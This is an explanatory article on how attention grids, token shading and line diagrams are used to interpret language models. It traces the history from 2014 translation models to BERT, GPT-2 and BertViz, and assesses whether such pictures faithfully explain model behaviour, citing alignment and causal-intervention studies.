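# Saliency maps, token highlighting and attention-line diagrams as explanations of language models

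## Tokens, attention weights and the three ways of drawing them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by running one repeatedly. The model does far too many multiplications and additions for anyone to follow one by one, so researchers draw pictures of them. The three standard kinds are a grid that sets one list of words against another, running text with some of its words shaded, and two columns of words joined by lines. The darkness of each cell, word or line represents a number. People use these pictures to try to answer practical questions. Nguyen (2026) gives an example in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, which is whether a made-up statement in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words.

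What a picture can support depends on which number somebody drew, and the candidates come from quite different places in the model.

### Tokens and predictions

Before a model receives a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit. After enough merges, most common words are single tokens (*Large Language Models*, 2026). The list of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives its size as about 50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. Some recent tokenizers also have tokens that span several words. Models also split the same word differently, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses "strawberry" as its example.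 A word split into three tokens gets three numbers, so whoever draws the picture must decide whether to add them, average them or show all three. In the simpler example "The cat sat", each word can be treated as one token.

Most current models predict the next token from those before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions. For the example:

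P(The cat sat) = P(The) × P(cat | The) × P(sat | The cat)

To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so each output token becomes part of the next input.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In a typical layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and those scores into probabilities.

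### How an attention head computes its weights

An attention head computes a new vector for a token as a weighted sum of vectors from that token and others. Uszkoreit (2017) explains the purpose in *Transformer*, the Google blog post announcing the model design of that name, with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". When a head computes the next vector for "bank", it can give "river" a large weight, so that the new vector reflects a river bank rather than a financial institution.

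The calculation itself comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices fixed in training, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token A should take from token B, the head multiplies A's query and B's key entry by entry and adds up the products. It divides this score by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, because large scores would leave training with almost no signal to work on. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These are the attention weights. Finally the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole procedure is

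Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In this example, "sat" is the attending token, the numbers are invented, and d = 64, as in the original Transformer. The dot products of its query with the keys of "The", "cat" and "sat" are 0, 15.6 and 5.5. Dividing by 8, the square root of d, gives 0, 1.95 and 0.69. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 7.03 and 1.99, which sum to 10.02, so the weights are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. If the value vectors, in the same order, are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head outputs (0.4, 0.9).

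All the standard drawings of attention show the three weights and leave out the value vectors. This matters because a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a Google model from 2018, and measured the lengths of the vectors after the head's last matrix multiplication. Within an average head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their mean, which would leave most rankings by weight roughly in place. In the most uneven head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The mismatch between weight and contribution was greatest for punctuation and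 for the marker tokens that BERT adds to its input, some of which act as attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but contribute little.

### Whole sentences and earlier tokens only

BERT processes a whole sentence at once, and any token can attend to any other, including later ones. In GPT-2 and the chatbots that followed it, tokens cannot attend to later ones, because these models are trained to predict the next token and a head with access to that token would copy it. Vaswani and colleagues block attention to later tokens in the part of their model that produces the translation. They set the scores of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0.

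The attention matrix collects one head's weights in a table with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token. For a model that sees only earlier tokens, the example might look like this (the second row is invented too):

| Attending token | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| sat | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The zeros fill the upper right corner, making the matrix triangular. In BERT, all nine cells could be nonzero. Because of the blocking, the first token, "The", can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1.00 in every head and for every text. The darkest cell in such a grid may therefore carry no information.

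Each matrix covers one head in one layer. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer and six layers in each of its two halves. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) points out that BERT-Large, with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 matrices for every input, so anyone who publishes just one has selected it from many. The row and column labels also become less exact with depth. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "cat" already includes information that earlier heads brought from other words, so a weight on "cat" is a weight on that mixture.

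In many recent models, the matrices cover only part of the model. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 17 of 27 model releases from 2026 as hybrids, which combine different mechanisms. In Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, two large Chinese models, three out of four layers compress the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size, from which no head can retrieve individual tokens. Only the fourth has attention weights to draw. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that, in experiments on hybrid models, removing just the earliest summary layer cut the accuracy of looking things up in the text to 0.05 or less, even though every ordinary attention layer was intact. A complete set of attention grids for such a model would therefore omit a layer it needs to look things up.

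### The same row as a grid, as shaded text and as lines

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the grid and the line diagram as two representations of the same attention matrix. Shaded text is a third, although it shows only one row at a time.

In a grid, the row for "sat" is a strip of three cells, of which the first is pale, the second dark and the third in between. The other rows lie above it. The grid's main strength is that it shows all pairs of tokens at once, so regular patterns in a head's attention appear as shapes. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a GPT-2 head in which nearly every token attends to the one before it. In a grid, that head appears as a dark stripe just below the main diagonal. The sentence is harder to read in a grid because it runs along two edges of a square, and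 for a text of several hundred tokens the labels become too small to read. The reader must also know which edge holds the attending tokens, since in a model like BERT a grid with its axes swapped looks just as reasonable.

Shaded text shows the row as the sentence itself, with "cat" in a strong colour, "sat" in a weaker one and "The" almost plain. Anybody can read this without instruction, and it works for a whole page. But each shaded copy shows the weights for only one attending token, so a text of 100 tokens needs 100 copies for a single head. A drawing that averages them no longer shows which token attended to which. Even in a single copy, readers can't see that "sat" is the attending token unless the designer marks it in some other way. The colour scale can also mislead. If it stretches from the smallest to the largest weight in the row, weights of 0.32 and 0.34 come out as pale and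 dark.

The two-column attention diagram shows the tokens twice. In Vig's tool, the attending tokens are on the left and the attended tokens are on the right. A heavy line runs from the left-hand "sat" to "cat", a lighter one to the right-hand "sat" and a faint one to "The". Colour identifies the head, so several heads can share one diagram. The reader can see the direction of attention and follow a single token's lines across. When the user selects one token, the tool hides the other lines and shades the attended tokens by weight, as in highlighted text but arranged in a column.

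Line diagrams quickly become unreadable as the text gets longer. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, three tokens need six lines and 100 need 5,050. Most designers respond by hiding the weak lines. *AttentionViz* (2023) keeps the two strongest for each token. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), on models that process images, lets the user set a threshold, such as the top 1%, and puts a grid beside the lines because it shows overall patterns more clearly. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) draws the tokens as a network and, to avoid a "hairball", shows only links stronger than 2.5 divided by the number of tokens. Such rules suit heads that concentrate their attention on a few tokens. With 100 tokens, that last threshold is 0.025. If a designer applied it to plain attention weights, a token that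 gave every token a weight of 0.01 would have no lines, and the picture would suggest that nothing happened when the head had averaged over the whole text.

### Three kinds of number behind the same shading

These drawings can also show quantities other than attention. A designer can shade "The cat sat" by at least three kinds of number, and the results can look alike. The numbers below are again invented, for a model that uses only earlier tokens.

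| Number that sets the shade | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in one head, with "sat" attending | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Saliency score for the target token "sat" | −0.01 | 0.10 | none |
| Probability the model gave the token before it appeared | none | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Attention weights are intermediate results that the program reads off while the model runs, without anyone having to choose an output first. They are never negative, and they describe one step in one head. The first row of the table is also easy to misread. The vector that the head builds at "sat" helps predict the token *after* "sat", perhaps "on". These weights cannot explain why the model wrote "sat", because they were computed after it was written.

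Saliency scores, which take extra computation, estimate how much each input token matters to one chosen output, the target token. One family of methods uses gradients, the rates at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Another removes a token and measures how the output changes. The second row uses the removal method. Given the full text "The cat", the model assigns "sat" a probability of 0.12. Without "cat" the probability falls to 0.02, so "cat" scores 0.10. Without "The" it rises to 0.13, so "The" scores −0.01. "sat" has no score because it was not yet part of the input.

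The scores mean little unless the reader knows the target and which tokens could receive a score. Nguyen shows this with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When one method is applied to the word "noir" and can score the model's earlier output as well as the prompt, it puts most of the score on "Le chien est". When it can score only the prompt, it highlights "black". Both maps are correct, but they cover different sets of tokens.

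The third row gives the probability that the model assigned to each token, and some drawings shade tokens by this value. The low figure for "cat" means that it was one of many words that could have followed "The". It does not mean that "cat" had little influence on what came next, and in the second row its influence is the largest. Other drawings use activations, such as the output of a single neuron in a feed-forward network at each token. These show where in the text the neuron responds but not, on their own, whether the response changed the prediction.

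### Faithful and plausible explanations

A picture can be convincing and wrong even when the number and the target are stated. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had often mixed up. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

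Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations can be plausible without being faithful. It explains a model's answers by colouring words in the text, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking colours and doubt the others, so they make better decisions than they would without the system, even though the colours have no connection to what the model did with the words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness to the user as a third property that needs its own test. An explanation can also be faithful but look odd, as when it highlights a comma that the model really did rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are only plausible, such as one that a judge reads beside a prediction that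 a defendant will reoffend.

The line from "sat" to "cat" is plausible because it seems to link a verb to its subject. It records one head's weights exactly, but whether it explains the model's next word has to be tested. The common test is erasure, a form of ablation (removing a part and measuring what changes). If the explanation is right, deleting the tokens with the highest scores should change the model's decision, and deleting those with the lowest should not.

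Like the pictures, the test assumes that each token contributes independently of the others. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which this assumption fails. The name "Rodney" occurs both in a claim and in the evidence for it, and the match between the two is what matters. A grid of scores for pairs of tokens can express this match, unlike a single score per token. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They ask researchers to stop sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful, and to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

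## The word grid in the 2014 translation model

Machine translation researchers used the grid to record word alignment before they used it to show attention. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) defines word alignment as finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. One sentence runs along the top of the grid and the other down the side, and a mark in a cell links two words. Older translation programs needed these links to break the translation of a sentence into the translation of its parts.

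Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, filled the cells with shades of grey instead of marks to show attention weights. They encouraged readers to see the weights as alignments. They describe a weight as the probability that one word is a translation of another, and Li counts more than 20 uses of "alignment" in their paper but only 3 of "attention".

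The 2014 model was designed to improve translation. Earlier neural models encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and translated long sentences poorly. The new model kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. On English-to-French news, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable model with a single vector.

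### How the model computes one row

The model consists of recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a vector, the state, from each word to the next. Its first half, the encoder, processes the English sentence with two networks, one running from left to right and the other from right to left. Each network produces a state of 1,000 numbers at every word. Bahdanau and colleagues join the two states into a single vector, which they call the word's annotation.

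The second half, the decoder, writes the French. Before it writes word i, a small network compares the decoder's latest state, s_{i−1}, with the annotation h_j of each English word and computes a score:

e_ij = vᵀ tanh(W s_{i−1} + U h_j)

Training sets the numbers in W, U and v, and the function tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the scores for all the English words into the weights α_ij. The decoder then receives the weighted sum

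c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

and uses it, together with its state and the previous French word, to compute the probabilities for word i. The annotation thus does the work of both the key and the value in a Transformer head. The model has only one such mechanism, so each sentence pair has exactly one grid and nobody has to pick a head or a layer.

The column labels are inexact, as in the later layers of a Transformer, because each annotation contains information about the whole sentence. In "the man said", the right-to-left network has already read "said" and "man" when it reaches "the", so the annotation of "the" contains information about all three words. The left-to-right network adds information about any preceding words. Bahdanau and colleagues note that recurrent networks represent recent words best, which keeps each annotation focused on its own word and the neighbouring ones. Still, even if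 the weight on "man" is low, "man" may have influenced the translation through the annotation of "the".

### Four sentences in grey

The figure contains four grids, with the English words along the horizontal axis and the French words the model generated along the vertical axis. Each cell's shade shows a weight, from black for 0 to white for 1. The weights in each row add up to 1, but those in a column need not, so an English word can receive little weight in every row.

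The caption describes the first sentence as arbitrary. The other three are a random sample of test sentences that had 10 to 20 words and no word outside the model's vocabulary of 30,000 per language. Random selection guards against picking only the best-looking examples, but the restrictions favour sentences that the model handles well. Its BLEU score was 34.16 on sentences without unknown words and 26.75 on the full test set.

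Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal, because English and French word order is largely the same. The first grid has an exception, where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". The row for "zone" is bright at "Area", two words past the diagonal, and the next two rows are bright at "Economic" and then "European". The model was trained only on pairs of sentences, without word alignments, so the reversed pattern is good evidence that the weights in the grid follow the correspondence between words at least some of the time.

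The second example is "the man", which became "l'homme". French has several words for "the" (le, la, les and l'), and the choice depends on the noun. A conventional alignment would link "the" only to "l'" and "man" only to "homme", so it would omit the information needed to choose the article. In the grid, the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man", and the authors say this is why the model chose the correct article. Their explanation is plausible, but the grid cannot confirm it, because the annotation of "the" already carries information about "man" and the model might have written "l'" even with all the weight on "the". The paper does not report a test that sets the weight on "man" to zero to see whether the article changes.

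Li points out that, in the same figure, the weight on "said" is nearly as large when the model writes the French full stop as when it writes "dit", the actual translation.

### A comparison with alignment programs

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how closely attention agrees with word alignment. They took recurrent translation models from the University of Edinburgh and ran fast-align, a separate statistical program, on each input and the model's translation of it. They calculated two scores. The match score is the percentage of output words for which the input word with the most attention is the one fast-align chose. The probability mass score is the average share of the attention weight that falls on fast-align's choice. An output word with 0.6 of its attention weight on the aligned input word counts fully towards the first score and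 as 0.6 towards the second.

These models split rare words into pieces, so the researchers had to convert the weights back to whole words. They added up the weights on the pieces of an input word and averaged the rows for the pieces of an output word.

| Direction of translation | Match score | Probability mass score |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
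| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |

In five of the six directions, the brightest cell in a row marks the aligned word about three times out of four. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to errors in fast-align's output. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the program with human annotators on German and English in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* and found an alignment error rate of 25.7%, where 0% means all the links agree with the human ones and 100% means none do.

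Errors by fast-align cannot explain the result for German to English. In the example that Koehn and Knowles print, every alignment point appears to be off by one position. The translations were still good, and they knew of no intuitive explanation. They call the case an outlier, although they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. A reader who knows no German would have little reason to distrust such a grid, since the points still form a neat diagonal when shifted by one word.

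The mismatch between a grid and an alignment can depend on small differences in the model's design, not only on the languages. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, also trained recurrent models to translate German into English. In their better model, which received the result of its previous attention step at each new step, 54% of the attention weight fell on the words that human annotators had aligned. Its alignment error rate was 37%, compared with 60% for a version trained on the same data without that connection.

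### Which words depart from alignment

Ghader and Monz also grouped the weights by the type of English word the model was writing, using 508 sentence pairs in which annotators had linked English words to their German counterparts. For numerals, 73% of the weight fell on the linked German words, compared with 68% for nouns, 66% for adjectives, 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up". Nouns were linked to 1.1 German words on average and verbs to 1.2, so the lower figure for verbs is not simply a result of their corresponding to more words.

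Much of the other weight went to words that could help. For verbs, 16% of this other weight went to adverbs and negations, 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. A model needs to know the subject, for instance, to choose between "comes" and "come".

The model predicted verbs better than nouns on average, even though its attention for verbs was much further from the human alignments. This suggests that these departures were not mistakes. Prediction quality also correlated less with alignment for verbs than for nouns. Ghader and Monz conclude that translating verbs requires attention to other words, but their correlations support only the weaker claim that such attention does little harm. They did not test the model with that attention removed. A verb may also be easy to predict from the English that the model has already written.

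Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, tested this last possibility in a German-to-English Transformer. They added small random changes to the vectors of either the source sentence or the translation so far, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In "ladies and gentlemen", "gentlemen" depended strongly on the English before it. At that step the model put a large weight on the end of the German sentence, where one token's value vector was close to zero, so the model took in little from the source. Words aligned to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker made up 60.6% of alignment errors in the best layer. A large weight in one of those columns may therefore mean the model was relying on its own earlier words.

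Another possible cause of poor alignments is the mixing of words in the encoder. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) tested models without an encoder and found that their alignments were better between German and English but worse between Chinese and English. Mixing therefore cannot be a general explanation.

### Grids that are off by one word

Later work offers a partial explanation for the shifted grids. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the decoder computes its attention weights before it predicts the next word. If two possible next words translate different source words, the weights are the same whichever one the decoder outputs, so they cannot be the correct alignment for both.

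The weights may instead reflect the word that the decoder has just read, the last word of the translation so far. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) allowed for this in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. Their recurrent decoder reads the previous output word and then computes the weights. When the weights came from comparing the decoder's state with the source vectors, they assigned the weights to the word just read rather than the predicted one.

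In Transformers, the right label for a row depends on the layer. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of "ein Schüler", German for "a student". When the decoder has read "a" and is about to write "student", heads in the early layers give large weights to "ein", and heads in the later layers give them to "Schüler". If the rows of an early layer's grid are labeled with the word about to be written, the row for "student" will point to "ein", and the whole grid will be off by one. Labeling each row with the word just read corrects this. Averaged over five training runs, the lowest error rate of any layer was 47.7% when rows were labeled with the word about to be written and 29.8% when they were labeled with the word just read. Taking the lengths of the vectors into account reduced the second figure to 25.0%.

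Chen and colleagues found the same division in a similar model. The third of its six layers was best at aligning the word just read, and the fifth was best at aligning the word about to be written. Labelling the rows with the word just read gave these error rates for German to English:

| Decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment error rate | 31.5% | 22.7% | 20.9% | 55.7% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

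Layer 5 is almost useless as an alignment with the label that works well for layer 3. Its error rate was 33.3% with the usual label, which is the word about to be written. Averaging the layers into one grid does not solve the problem, because it combines rows that belong to different words. The averaged grid's error rate was 40.9% with the usual label and 54.7% with the other.

The same researchers tested which of the two words the decoder's vectors represent. They trained a small network to recover each word from the vector at its position. In every layer, it identified more than 98% of the words just read, but at most 83.5% of the words about to be written. This makes sense, since the decoder has received the first word as input and still has to predict the second.

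None of this fully explains what Koehn and Knowles saw. The two later teams studied Transformers with six decoder layers, while the 2017 grids came from recurrent models. The layer finding shows how a model can translate well and still produce a grid that is off by one word, but not why this happened in only one of the six directions, German to English.

Researchers could find the shift only because people can say which German word an English word translates. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation* limits its argument to the weights between a source sentence and its translation, noting that attention within one sentence does not align the two. There is no comparable set of right answers for a grid of one sentence against itself, as in BERT or GPT-2.

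## The two-column line diagram in the first Transformer

Each diagram in the appendix of *Attention Is All You Need* shows a sentence written out twice, with coloured lines joining the tokens of the two copies. Vaswani and colleagues credit Llion Jones, one of the paper's eight authors, with the visualizations. In the main text, they mention interpretability as a possible "side benefit" of the new design.

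The first drawing shows only the lines that start at the word "making". Many heads give weight to "more difficult", which comes some way later and completes the phrase "making ... more difficult". The next drawing concerns the pronoun "its". One part shows every line of head 5, and the other shows only the lines from "its", for heads 5 and 6. The lines from "its" are "very sharp", meaning that nearly all the weight goes to very few tokens. The last two drawings show two heads with different patterns.

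Each line runs from a token to one it attends to, with colour showing the attention head and darkness showing the attention weight, as in Vig's later tool. The diagrams show attention in the encoder, so "making" can have lines to words that come after it, which would not be possible in GPT-2.

Every drawing shows heads from layer 5 of the encoder, so most of the model is missing. The base version of the model has 48 heads in the encoder and 96 in the decoder. The decoder has twice as many because each of its layers has eight heads for the translation so far and another eight for the source sentence.

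Vaswani and colleagues describe the two heads in the "its" drawing as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", or working out what a pronoun refers to. They are less cautious about the contrasting heads, which they say "clearly learned to perform different tasks". The drawings show that these heads have different attention patterns, but not whether they do different jobs in the model.

### The animal and the street

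Uszkoreit, another of the eight authors, made a stronger claim in Google's blog post of August 2017. His example uses two sentences, "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "too wide". "It" refers to the animal in the first and to the street in the second. A French translation has to show the difference, because "animal" is masculine and takes "il", while "rue" (street) is feminine and takes "elle". The Transformer translated both sentences correctly, unlike the Google Translate model of the time.

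The figure shows the attention weights from "it" in one of eight heads, between the fifth and sixth layers of the encoder. "Animal" gets more weight in the sentence with "tired", and "street" gets more in the sentence with "wide". Uszkoreit writes that the model "clearly identified the two nouns", that the amount of attention "reflects its choice", and that the picture gives some insight into "how the network made the decision".

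The figure alone cannot support the last of these claims. A head compares the query of "it" with the key of each noun, so the ranking of the two nouns can change only if at least one of those vectors has changed. Because the sentences differ only in their last word, earlier layers must have carried information from "tired" or "wide" to "it" or to the nouns before this head computed its weights. Those layers may already have resolved what "it" refers to, and this head may only have copied the noun's gender. The French pronoun may also not have depended on this head at all, since the decoder can take information directly from "tired", "animal" and every other word.

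A proper test would change the attention weights, and Uszkoreit reports no such test. Researchers could run the sentence with "tired", replace this head's weights with those from the sentence with "wide", leave everything else alone and see whether "il" becomes "elle". They would need to repeat this with many sentence pairs, and with other heads for comparison. If swapping any head's weights had the same effect, the head in the picture would not be special.

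Later work on pronouns includes comparisons of this kind. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), switching off a set of heads identified as important caused large drops in accuracy, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) shows why the line to a noun may represent only the last step of a process. Some heads in layer 23 attend to the words that a pronoun could refer to. Separate interventions on their queries, keys and values showed that the values depended on the output of earlier heads, most strongly on one in layer 17. A line diagram of layer 23 would not show this dependence.

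Uszkoreit similarly writes that, in his example sentence, Google's English-French model settles the meaning of "bank" in a single step by attending to "river". His post has no figure or measurement for that example.

Alammar (2018) reused the animal sentence in the blog post *The Illustrated Transformer* and described the picture more modestly. He writes that when the model encodes "it", part of the attention mechanism focuses on "The Animal" and mixes part of that phrase's representation into the representation of "it". His description covers what the head computes, but not what the rest of the model does with the result.

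### From Jones's code to BertViz

Jones's drawing code became part of Tensor2Tensor, Google's software library for training such models. The script *babi_attention.js*, from a project based on that library, shows how much the appearance of such a drawing depends on the settings. The user picks a layer from a menu and switches heads on or off with coloured boxes. The script sets the opacity of each line to the attention weight divided by the number of heads switched on. A weight of 0.8 therefore produces a faint line of opacity 0.1 when eight heads are on, but a line of opacity 0.8 when only one is on. Pointing at a token hides all the other tokens' lines and draws the remaining ones at full strength, however many heads are on.

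Vig adapted Jones's tool to BERT and GPT-2 in 2019 and released it as BertViz. The original diagram became its attention-head view, and Vig added two more views. The model view is a table of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head, and clicking a thumbnail enlarges it. The neuron view shows each step in calculating one token's attention weights, including the individual entries of the query and the keys.

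Vig used the neuron view on a GPT-2 head whose weights shrink with distance from the attending token. The queries were nearly the same for every token except the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the words. A few vector entries appeared to produce most of the decay. The line diagram shows the lines fading but not the vectors behind the pattern.

His best-known example is about gender. GPT-2 continued the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" with a reply that seems to come from the nurse. When the last word was "He", it wrote "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", so "he" is the doctor. In one head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". In a first version of the paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig concluded that the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender".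 In the later version, he calls the head a source of "potential model bias". This fits the evidence better, since the example uses one pair of texts and one chosen head.

The first version also included a plan to measure how attention affects predictions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests that "she" is the farmer. They computed the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. They then ran the prompt with "he" in place of "she", copied the attention weights from that run into the run with "she", and measured how much the ratio changed. Because the words stayed the same, any change came from the attention weights.

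In the small version of GPT-2, changing the weights of only 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144. Head 10 in layer 5, which Vig had earlier picked out by eye, was one of the three heads with the largest effects. It attends to the person who fits the stereotype. Of the other two, one attends to the words just after that person, and the other attends to the person who does not fit the stereotype. Visual inspection had found a head that matters, but a search for lines from "she" to "nurse" would have missed the other two.

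Replacing "she" with "he" in the prompt had a modest effect. It raised the ratio by an average of 25% in the 87 examples left after the researchers removed those with negative or very small effects, and by about 12% across all 160. The attention heads carried more than half of the effect, and the rest reached the output by other routes, such as the vector of the pronoun itself. The experiment supports the claim that these attention weights influence the continuation, which the original line diagram could only suggest.

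### Many sentences at once

BertViz shows one text at a time, so users have to check examples one by one to see whether a pattern recurs. *AttentionViz* (2023) instead plots 200 sentences together. Each token appears twice in a scatterplot, once as a query and once as a key, which gives about 10,000 points for each head. The program usually places a query close to the keys with which it has high attention scores. The average correlation between distance and score was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match.

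Some shapes correspond to particular attention patterns. In one BERT head, for example, the points form a spiral because each token attends to the next one. To check an interpretation of a shape, the user can click on a point and open a two-column diagram of its sentence, modelled on BertViz.

The user can also hide tokens in this diagram, and the program then rescales the remaining weights. Suppose a token's attention weight is 0.9 on one word and 0.05 on another. Hiding the first word raises the second word's weight to 0.5 and makes its faint line a strong one. Rescaling helps the user find patterns that a dominant token would obscure, but the line no longer shows the weight that the model used.

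One expert interviewed for AttentionViz asked how to know whether to trust its scatterplots, because squeezing 64-number vectors into two or three dimensions distorts the distances between them. The plots also leave out the value vectors. The paper describes AttentionViz as a tool for exploration and suggests adding ways to test hypotheses.

### One drawing out of 144

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one sentence yields 144 line diagrams. Someone who searches all of them for a line from a pronoun to the right noun has a good chance of finding one, regardless of what the heads compute.

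The animal sentence has 11 words. Suppose every head put most of its weight for "it" on one of the other ten words, at random and independently in the two versions. The probability that a given head would put most weight on "animal" in the "tired" version and on "street" in the "wide" version is 1 in 100. With 48 heads, as in the encoder of the base Transformer, the probability that at least one would do so is 38%. With 144 heads it is 76%. These are not estimates for Google's model, because real heads are not random and many of them attend to the neighbouring word in almost any sentence. But they show why a reader needs to know how many heads someone examined before choosing one. Uszkoreit's caption gives the number of heads in the layer but doesn't explain why this one was chosen.

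Testing the chosen head on new sentences can show whether it follows a real regularity, because a head that matched by luck will soon fail.

### Clark's tests of grammar and reference

Linguists' annotations can serve as correct answers for some relations within a sentence, such as the one between a verb and its object. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used these annotations to score all 144 heads of BERT-base. For each word, they treated the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. They ignored BERT's marker tokens and combined the weights of split words much as Koehn and Knowles had done for translation.

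The annotated sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*. The annotation links almost every word to one other word that it depends on, such as a direct object to its verb or an article to its noun. For comparison, Clark and colleagues used a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, with the best distance for each relation. For direct objects, the rule picks the word two places to the left, which finds the verb in "read the book" but not in "read the long book".

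This table gives the best head for several relations. Head 8-10 is head 10 in layer 8.

| Attending word and correct target | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifier to the main noun of a compound | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
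| Subject to its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Any word to the word it depends on | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Head 8-10 is more than twice as accurate as the rule, so neither word order nor the choice of one sentence explains its lines from objects to verbs. For compounds, head 4-10 is right about 70% of the time, but always picking the next word is equally accurate. The comparison is necessary because a few well-chosen diagrams would make head 4-10 look specialized for compounds.

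No single head comes close to a full grammatical analysis. The best one finds the right word 34.5% of the time, only 8.2 points more than the simple rule. Clark and colleagues warn that their example drawings show relations that heads handle particularly well.

They also trained a small program to combine the weights of all 144 heads, and it found the right word 61% of the time. Adding word vectors from a separate program raised this to 77%, compared with 58% for a program that used word vectors and distances without BERT's attention. The weights therefore contain much grammatical information, but it is spread over many heads. Because the small program learned how to combine the heads' weights, the result does not show that BERT combines them in the same way.

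To test pronouns and other repeated references, the researchers used texts in which annotators had marked which expressions refer to the same thing. Head 5-4 picked a correct earlier expression 65% of the time. A rule-based system that compares wording, number and gender scored 69%, and always picking the nearest other expression scored 27%. For pronouns alone, the head scored 64% and the rule-based system 70%, so even in BERT's best head for this task, the darkest line from a pronoun leads to a wrong word about one time in three.

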